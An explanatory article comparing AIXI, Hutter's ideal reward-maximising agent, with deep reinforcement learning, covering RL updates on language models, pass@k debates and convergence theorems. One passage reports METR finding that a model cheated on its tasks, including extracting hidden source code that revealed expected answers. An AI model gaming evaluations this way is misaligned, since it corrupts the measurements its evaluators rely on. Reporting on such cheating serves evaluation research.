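# Deep reinforcement learning and AIXI: what each can guarantee, and what agent-foundations researchers see as the gap

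## What are AIXI and deep reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with agents that learn to act from a numerical reward. The agent acts and receives a number that measures how well it is doing, but nobody tells it which action was correct. In deep reinforcement learning, or deep RL, the part that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers have used deep RL to make programs that play video games and Go, and they use it as one stage in building today's chatbots and software agents.

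AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can run it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined decision theory, a way to choose the best action when the odds are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, a way to assign odds when they are unknown. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

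### The loop of action, observation and reward

In both deep RL and AIXI, the agent takes an action at every time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on agents like AIXI, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

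The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, and the value of a policy is its expected return in a given environment.

An infinite sum of rewards may have no finite total, so theorists either stop counting at a fixed last step or discount later rewards. The horizon is how far ahead rewards still matter. Under the usual geometric discount, each step counts for a fixed fraction of the step before. If that fraction is 0.99, all but 1% of the total weight falls within the next 459 steps. The horizon greatly affects behaviour. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very bad chess, even if it earned points for the pieces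 on the board.

Most RL theory simplifies the problem by assuming that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the agent can forget everything earlier. Most of the old Atari video games fit this description once the agent treats the last four screen images as one observation. Ordinary life mostly doesn't fit it. For example, a shopper in a supermarket can't see the kitchen at home and has to remember what was missing from it.

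AIXI does not make the assumption and treats the entire history as its state. Each state therefore occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, but the standard algorithms for MDPs rely on visiting each state many times.

A second common assumption, which safety arguments rely on heavily, is that the environment contains no traps. A trap is an outcome from which the agent can never recover the reward it could have had. Leike's example is a robot that drives off a cliff. An Atari game has no traps in this sense, since a player who loses starts again. The formal way to rule out traps is to assume ergodicity, which means, roughly, that the agent can always get back to every state. Leike distinguishes a stronger and a weaker version of this assumption. In an ergodic MDP, every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected time. In a weakly communicating MDP, at least one policy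 does, so a route back always exists, but a badly chosen policy may never take it. AIXI's definition requires neither property, and an agent meant for the real world could hardly rely on either.

### AIXI's formula, piece by piece

If an agent knows its environment exactly, including the probability of every response, it can find the best action by working backwards from the last step. It averages over the environment's possible responses and, at each of its own moves, chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. This procedure is called expectimax. Hutter remarks in the 2003 article that this part is unremarkable. The problem becomes difficult when the agent does not know the environment.

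AIXI treats computer programs as hypotheses about its environment. The programs run on a universal machine *U*, which can run any program. A program *q* counts as a possible environment if it reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards in response. Some of these programs encode the rules of chess or simulate a room, but most don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

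Each program $q$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is called the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. A program's weight equals the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit, which is 1 in 8 for any particular three-bit program. The prior combines Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the facts with Ockham's advice to prefer the simple ones.

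Solomonoff had used the prior for pure prediction, where the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. Bayesian prediction from this prior is called Solomonoff induction. If some computable probability distribution generates the data, the squared errors of the predictions have a finite expected total, even over an infinite future. The bound on that total grows with the distribution's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

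The agent then learns by Bayesian updating, which raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted the evidence well and lowers the weight of the others. Because the programs are deterministic, the agent discards any that would have printed something other than what it saw, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

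Putting the pieces together gives AIXI's action at step *k* of a life that lasts *m* steps, in the form that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, uses:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print a given complete sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r* in response to the actions *a*. That sequence is the real past followed by an imagined future. The square brackets contain the total reward in that imagined future. The remaining sums and maxima are the expectimax procedure, and they alternate because the agent will choose each later action after seeing the results of the earlier ones. The "arg max" at the front returns the best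 action rather than its value.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines the same agent more compactly, as the optimal policy in a weighted mixture of all the candidate environments. The mixture is usually written as the Greek letter ξ (xi), which gives AIXI the "XI" in its name.

AIXI's definition leaves open the choice of machine *U*, which determines program lengths and therefore the weights in its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for single-agent RL but warns that a badly chosen prior can keep it from ever converging to optimal behaviour.

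### A worked example

Cut the infinite list of programs down to two, and give the agent two actions, L and R.

| Program | Length | Weight | Normalised weight | Reward for L | Reward for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

Normalising means dividing each weight by their sum, 5/32, so that the two add up to 1.

With one step left, L is worth 0.3 for certain and R is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent picks L.

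With two steps left, the agent takes R first instead of L. L gives the same reward under both programs, so the agent learns nothing by taking it first, and the best it can do afterwards is take L again, for a total of 0.60. Taking R first shows which program is true. With probability 0.8 the reward is 0, which rules out program B, and the agent switches to L for 0.3. With probability 0.2 the reward is 1, which rules out program A, and the agent takes R again for another 1. The expected total is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.64, more than the 0.60 from taking L twice.

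This agent explores because its calculation counts what it would do with the information, not because anyone gave it curiosity or told it to experiment. When it has longer to use that information, less likely hypotheses become worth testing. In this example, R is worth trying with one step to go only if program B has a weight above 0.3. The threshold falls to about 0.18 with two steps to go and about 0.04 with ten.

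This no longer holds if program A contains a trap, where choosing R gives no reward and also ends all reward for good. With *n* steps left, R is now worth 0.2*n* and L is worth 0.3*n*, so the agent stays with L however large *n* is and never finds out which program is true. This protects it if A is true, but if B is true, the agent gets 0.7 less reward per step than it would from R, for the rest of its life.

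### How deep RL works

Deep RL trains a neural network and uses no list of hypotheses. In its most direct form, the network takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. The system samples an action, collects the reward, and repeats this many times. A training algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's values to make well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely (a policy-gradient update). After enough rounds, the network may play a game well without anyone having programmed a strategy.

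Another family of methods trains the network to estimate returns. The deep Q-network, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2013 to play Atari games, took in the screen pixels and estimated the future score for each joystick move. The agent usually made the move with the highest estimate. It stored its recent experience and repeatedly trained the network on random samples from it.

Such a system explores more crudely than the agent in the worked example, making a random move with some fixed probability. Leike gives the game *Montezuma's Revenge* as a case where this fails. The player has to get past several obstacles to a key before earning any points, and random moves almost never get that far, so the original deep Q-network scored nothing. Later systems explore better because their designers added ways to do so, whereas AIXI's exploration follows from its definition.

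In the largest systems today, RL starts from a network that has already learned to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, rather than from random values. This pretraining gives the network a great deal of knowledge before RL begins. In the RL stage, an action is a piece of text or a whole answer, and the reward might come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI was built around rewards because of the promise of RL, and that next-token prediction is now the main training method for frontier systems, though RL still has an important role. AIXI begins with only a preference for short programs, and Hutter concedes in the 2012 article that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or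 it would run out of battery.

### A definition and a training procedure

Both practical RL and the theory around AIXI include model-based and model-free agents, so this distinction does not separate the two. AIXI itself is model-based, meaning that it predicts how the environment will respond and plans with those predictions. Kim and Lee note that the dominant methods in practical RL are model-free, meaning that they learn values or policies directly from experience. But their paper also defines a model-free agent for the same very general class of environments as AIXI. This agent predicts its own returns and never simulates the world.

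AIXI is a definition of ideal behaviour, while deep RL is a training procedure. Given the machine *U*, the possible actions and percepts, and the length of the agent's life, AIXI's formula determines what the agent does after every possible history, apart from ties. Even a complete description of a deep RL system's network, rewards and algorithm doesn't determine the policy it will learn, because two runs that differ only in their random starting values can end in different policies. The difference is similar to that between the perfect move in a chess position, which the rules define, and a program built to find good moves.

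In a 2012 article, Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Leike also sees AIXI as describing what a very strong agent would do, leaving aside the details of how it learns, and rejects it as a prescription for building one.

Many of the people who care about such a definition work in agent foundations, which seeks mathematical accounts of goals, beliefs and decisions that would hold for very capable agents, however they are built. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a sequence of posts on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, argues that the theory of AIXI should be a central paradigm for the field. It proposes that researchers restate the familiar informal complaints about AIXI as precise claims within that theory, and predicts that many of the faults can be repaired there or never arise in practice. The sequence is a proposal for the field's direction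 and doesn't show that agent-foundations researchers as a group have settled on AIXI.

Whether deep RL or AIXI is a viable alternative to the other therefore depends on the job. Building capable agents requires something that runs on real hardware in a reasonable time. For safety proofs, researchers need to be able to state exactly what the agent is and prove something about what it will do, and whether it can run matters much less. A third job is to serve as a basis for safe designs, which engineers could modify and build on to produce a system that stays safe in use.

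AIXI can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, a proof that AIXI would behave badly in some situation would show that it is useful as a subject of proofs, but would count against using it as the basis for a design.

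## How far has deep reinforcement learning got towards general agents?

Deep RL has long produced capable agents. But the most capable agents today are language models that were pretrained before any RL, so only part of their ability comes from RL. Researchers disagree about how large that part is, and a numerical example of a single RL update makes their disagreement easier to follow.

### An RL update on a language model

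RL on a language model is simplest when a program can check the answers. The program, called a verifier, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A widely used algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest of the group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write as

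$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer *i*, $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model answers a maths question four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The algorithm then moves the network's parameters θ a small step in the direction

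$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The term after the advantage is the direction that most increases the log probability of answer $y_i$ to question *x*. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Suppose a model stores a separate score for every possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential (softmax) rule. Because the four advantages add up to zero, the update changes only the scores of the four sampled answers, each in proportion to its advantage. If each sampled answer starts with a probability of 10% and the step size is 0.1, the correct answer rises to 11.9%, each wrong one falls to 9.4%, and all other answers together stay at almost exactly 60%.

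A real network writes an answer one fragment at a time, using shared parameters rather than a separate score for each answer. The update therefore also affects similar answers to other questions, which is how the model generalises. Every fragment of the correct answer gets the same +1.73, even if it belongs to a false step that didn't make the result wrong.

If all four answers are wrong or all four are right, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the question has no effect on the model.

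GRPO is model-free, but other deep RL systems learn a model of the environment and use it to plan or train. DeepMind's MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and promising moves, and before each move it searches through possible continuations in its learned model. It learned Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules during its search. The Dreamer agents learn to predict a compressed version of what they will observe, and train their policy on sequences generated by the learned model. Both are closer to AIXI than GRPO is, but each learns a single model of its particular environment, whereas AIXI weighs every computable model.

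### What trained agents can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task and fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The agent itself may take much more or less time.

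In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later, at 320 minutes. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. These figures depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. METR had just changed its tasks and testing software, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. By May, the best agents had reached the limit of the test. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

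In June, cheating made the figures even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remains for the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

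Genewein and colleagues give examples of what agents have done outside benchmarks, such as moving a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting patches for them. They cite OpenAI's own account for the Linux result.

None of these figures separates the effect of RL from that of pretraining. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, links RL to the pace of progress. It estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that is right, part of the recent speed comes from a rise in RL spending that can't continue indefinitely.

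### What RL adds to pretraining

To find out what RL adds, researchers usually compare a base model, which has had pretraining but no RL, with the same model after RL. They give both models many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If RL had created new abilities, the RL-trained model should solve problems that the base model fails however many attempts it gets.

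Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with their base models on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The researchers conclude that current RL mostly makes good answers more likely when the base model could already produce them.

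Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over so many attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain the result, at least on those questions.

Maths and code are common in pretraining data, and RL might add more on tasks the base model has seen less of. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three benchmarks of tool use over many turns, comparing 14 base models with the finished versions their developers released after post-training. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the finished model gained less than the base model from extra attempts, up to 128. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma-4-31B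 solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the finished version. But the finished version solved 26% of the tasks every time, while the base model solved none that reliably. Most users would prefer the finished version, although the base model may suit someone who can check hundreds of attempts automatically. The results can't be attributed to RL alone, because the developers' training recipes include other kinds of fine-tuning and aren't fully disclosed.

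A lower pass@256 also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. At *p* = 1/8, pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its score on other problems. The argument oversimplifies slightly, because a success in eight attempts doesn't show that *p* is as high as 1/8. At *p* = 0.01, pass@256 is about 92%, which leaves some room for improvement.

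Chen and colleagues also found directly that, during ordinary RL, some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. GRPO with the formula above would do nothing on such problems. Their verifier gives −1 for a wrong answer, so an algorithm that doesn't subtract the group's mean can still make the failed answers less likely.

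It is hard to tell whether RL has given a model a new ability when nobody knows exactly what the base model saw in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that size, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond what the base model could solve. An answer counted as correct only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't account for the gains.

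In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then applied RL to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why pass@1 rose throughout while pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

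The effect of RL also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports sharpening when RL followed fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions, but improvements in both pass@1 and pass@32 when RL started directly from a pretraining checkpoint. The paper suggests that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, leaving little to discover through RL.

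Longer training may also make a difference. ProRL (2025) trains for many more steps on a wider range of tasks, and periodically resets the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far. It claims that RL of this kind does extend what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes cancelling a long run after a shorter one showed no such gain: with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the RL-trained model 19. This is weak evidence against ProRL, because the shorter run didn't use the ProRL recipe and 30 problems is a small sample.

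Cai and colleagues obtained a clearer gain by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a few of the teacher's solutions and then applied GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain is due to the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's reasoning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

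Most of these results make sense if RL needs at least occasional success to learn from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar view as the current consensus. The base model need not set a permanent limit, however. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing new training problems as the model improves, because problems that were once too hard will come within reach. It is still unclear how far this can go.

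Pretraining also affects how much RL can achieve. In the chess experiments, models with a lower prediction error after pretraining performed better after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share of computing power for RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. No one knows whether those shares apply to frontier models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining, because skills missing at the end of pretraining are hard to add in a short post-training stage.

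### What remains hard

RLVR needs a verifier, and much valuable work has none. A program can check code by running a test suite, but it can't reliably tell good legal advice from bad. Developers can use human ratings instead, but these are expensive. Even where a verifier exists, it usually checks only the final result. Zhang and colleagues found that also rewarding correct intermediate steps improved their models' reasoning. However, they could do this because they had generated every problem themselves and knew the correct steps.

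Long tasks make rewards rarer. In Shen and colleagues' puzzles, a single wrong move means no reward. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a 10-step task of this kind 35% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 0.5% of the time. About 96% of groups of eight attempts at the longer task would contain no success, and the agent would learn nothing from them under GRPO. After RL, the chess models considered more alternative moves but looked no further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

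Most language-model agents also stop updating their parameters once training ends, though they can still use information in their current context. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton expect imitation of human data to reach its limits, and propose agents that learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on the effects of their actions. AlphaZero, the best-known precedent, learned from self-play alone and became stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, which had started from human games.

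Shen and colleagues doubt that language models can do without human data yet, because an untrained network has so many possible outputs that it would almost never earn a reward. Agents' own experience could still take over from human data later. Genewein and colleagues think data from agents' interactions may get AI developers past a shortage of high-quality training data.

An agent that learns for years would also face loss of plasticity, in which a neural network gradually becomes worse at learning new things as its training continues. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study a setting in which the ability to keep learning is essential. The big world hypothesis is that the world is too big for any agent to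 learn completely, so an agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. They measured how much better an agent predicted its own experience when it kept learning than when it stopped. Ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain this advantage, while deep linear networks, which are much simpler, sustained more of it as they grew larger. The task was synthetic, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

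AIXI keeps updating throughout its lifetime and never loses plasticity, but only because its definition sets no limit on memory or computing time.

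## What can be proved about deep reinforcement learning?

Researchers have proved that several RL algorithms eventually find the best policy, but only in environments small enough for the agent to keep a table with an entry for every state and action. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, and most of these guarantees no longer hold. The remaining results are weaker and concern the reward an agent earns under training conditions.

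### Learning with a table

Q-learning is the algorithm that the deep Q-network adapts to neural networks. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s′*, it changes its estimate to

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

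Here α is the step size and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the old estimate is 0, the reward is 1 and the best estimate in the next state is 5. With γ = 0.9 the term in brackets is 5.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.55.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true Q-values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The environment is a finite MDP, and the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action.
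- The rewards are bounded, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets this condition, while a constant step size doesn't.

The proof uses the agent's past steps to define an artificial game in which a player replays randomly chosen old steps. The agent's current estimates are exactly the right values for this game, and the game comes to resemble the real environment as the agent accumulates more steps.

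The theorem sets no time limit. It also doesn't require the agent's steps to form one continuous run, so an experimenter may put the agent back in any state at any time. Such resets can free the agent from a trap. Without them, an agent that falls into a trap can't keep trying every action in the states outside it, so the theorem no longer applies.

A stronger kind of result limits how much an agent loses while it is still learning. This loss, called regret, is the difference between the reward an optimal policy would have earned on average and the reward the agent earned. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved a regret bound for an algorithm called UCRL2. The algorithm keeps a set of all the MDPs that are statistically plausible given its experience. It picks the one that would allow the highest average reward and follows a near-optimal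 policy for it. If this choice was too optimistic, new data will eventually rule it out.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after *T* steps is at most

$$34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}$$

where *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of actions and every reward lies between 0 and 1. *D* is the diameter of the MDP. For each pair of states, there is a policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average, and the diameter is the expected time for the slowest pair.

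The diameter matters because exploration can take the agent to a bad part of the environment. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner show that starting in a bad state rather than a good one lowers total reward by at most *D*. The agent could always travel to the good state first, in at most *D* steps on average, missing at most 1 unit of reward per step.

Since the bound grows with the square root of *T*, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. But for an MDP with 10 states, 2 actions and a diameter of 10, with δ at 5%, the bound exceeds *T* for roughly the first 530 million steps. An agent can't lose more than 1 per step, so until then the bound gives no information. UCRL2 would probably do much better than the bound suggests in most environments of this size, because the bound has to cover the worst one.

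No algorithm can avoid the dependence on the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, provided $D$, $S$, $A$ and $T$ are large enough. The regret of a later algorithm, UCRL-V, matches this growth rate up to logarithmic factors, according to *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019).

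### What a trap does to the bound

Suppose an environment contains a pit, and the agent's best policy for getting out succeeds with probability *p* at each step. The expected time to escape is 1/*p* steps, and the diameter is at least that large. Reducing *p* from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises this minimum from 100 to 10,000 and makes the regret bound 100 times larger. If *p* is 0, the pit is a trap, and the diameter and the regret bound are both infinite.

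An agent may still do well in an MDP with an infinite diameter if the diameter is infinite only because the agent can't reach some state that it has never visited. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) studies an agent that could double its average reward by reaching a better state, if that state is reachable. The agent can't distinguish a state that it reaches with a tiny probability from one that it can never reach, so it can't safely stop trying. The paper proves that this rules out logarithmic regret, which UCRL2 achieves in MDPs with a finite diameter, but regret that grows with the square root of time is still possible in the example. A real trap is worse, because an agent that has to discover traps by experiment may lose reward at every later step, and AIXI faces the same risk.

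Many leading RL algorithms assume an ergodic MDP, as Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. That assumption is reasonable for a language model that gets a fresh question after every answer, but less so for an agent that can delete files or send money.

Even without traps, the bound is useless for a language model because there are too many states. If a state is a text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{4699}$ states. Almost none of them will appear in training even once, let alone infinitely often, so the model has to generalise from those that do.

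### What function approximation breaks

In RL, function approximation means calculating value estimates from a limited number of adjustable parameters. Updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for other states, which can make learning diverge.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy demonstrated this in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (1996) with an environment of two states. The agent always moves from the first state to the second and then stays there. Every reward is 0, so both states have a true value of 0. The algorithm describes each state by one number, called a feature: 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. It estimates a state's value by multiplying its feature by an adjustable weight *w*, so both estimates are exactly right when *w* = 0.

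*Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides with textbook extracts, gives a simpler version in which the algorithm updates only the first state. Start with *w* = 1, a discount factor *g* of 0.9 and a step size *a* of 0.1. The estimates are 1 for the first state and 2 for the second. Since the first state leads to the second, its estimate ought to be 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is 0.8 too high for the current value. The algorithm closes a tenth of this gap and raises *w* to 1.08. But this also raises the estimate for the second state, to 2.16, and the gap grows to 0.864. In general, each update gives

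$$w\leftarrow\big(1+a(2g-1)\big)\,w$$

With these numbers, every update multiplies *w* by 1.08. After 100 updates it is about 2,200, although the correct value is 0. A smaller step size only slows the growth, and *w* grows without limit whenever *g* is above 0.5.

In the original version, each round fits both states at once by least squares. This multiplies *w* by 1.2*g*, which is 1.08 when *g* is 0.9, so *w* diverges for any *g* above 5/6. A table would avoid the problem because raising the first state's estimate would not change the second's.

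Updating the states as often as the agent visits them would also solve it. An update in the second state compares its estimate, 2*w*, with 0.9 × 2*w* and multiplies *w* by 0.96. Two of these updates are enough to cancel one update in the first state, and the agent spends nearly all its time in the second. More generally, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* that when the estimates are a weighted sum of fixed features, learning the value of a fixed policy converges if the algorithm samples states as often as that policy visits them in the long run. With other sampling frequencies, it can diverge.

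Value estimates can diverge when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping (learning estimates from other estimates) and off-policy learning (learning about one policy from the behaviour of another). The lecture slides call this combination the deadly triad. Any two of the three are safe together, at least in the simple linear case. The slides also cover Baird's counterexample, a complete seven-state environment where the estimates diverge even though the correct values are available and the calculation contains no randomness.

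The deep Q-network combines all three. Replaying old experience and calculating targets from an older copy of the network make it more stable, but neither technique always prevents divergence. In the two-state example with updates only in the first state, holding the target fixed means *w* can approach 1.8 times its old value before the next copy. This repeats after each copy, so *w* still diverges. Yet the deep Q-network learned to play many Atari games well, so the possibility of divergence doesn't show that it will happen in a particular task.

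Convergence is harder to prove for neural networks than for fixed features. In 2016, Leike reported that no convergence guarantee was known for nonlinear function approximation. Researchers have since proved convergence for some very wide networks, which change so little during training that they behave almost like linear models. These proofs mostly don't cover networks that learn new features, and learning features is a large part of why deep learning works.

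GRPO avoids the triad because it uses the final rewards of whole answers and doesn't bootstrap. Its updates still aren't guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Guaranteed improvement, from TRPO to PPO

A more modest aim is to prove that each update makes the policy better. In 2015, John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which starts from such a result. It is difficult to predict the return of a new policy from data that the old one collected, because the new policy will visit different states. The TRPO theorem limits the error:

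$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;L(\pi_{\text{new}})-\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

Here η is the policy's true expected return, and *L* is an estimate of it, calculated as if the new policy visited the same states as the old one. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the old policy's average choice in that state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The last factor is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state, which measures how much the old and new action probabilities differ. If an update raises *L* by more than the penalty, the new policy is certain to have a higher expected return.

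The penalty shrinks faster than the predicted gain as the step gets smaller, so if the old policy leaves room for improvement in *L*, a small enough step always improves the policy. But the step may have to be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest advantage of 1 and a divergence of 0.01, the penalty is 39,600 × 0.01 = 396. If no reward exceeds 1, the largest possible return is only 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A divergence of 0.01 is already a small change, about the same as raising the probability of one of two equally likely actions from 50% to 57%. A penalty of 1 would allow that probability to rise only to about 50.4%.

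The practical version of TRPO therefore drops the penalty and sets a fixed limit on the average divergence, which it estimates from samples. This allows steps large enough to be useful, but the theorem no longer covers them.

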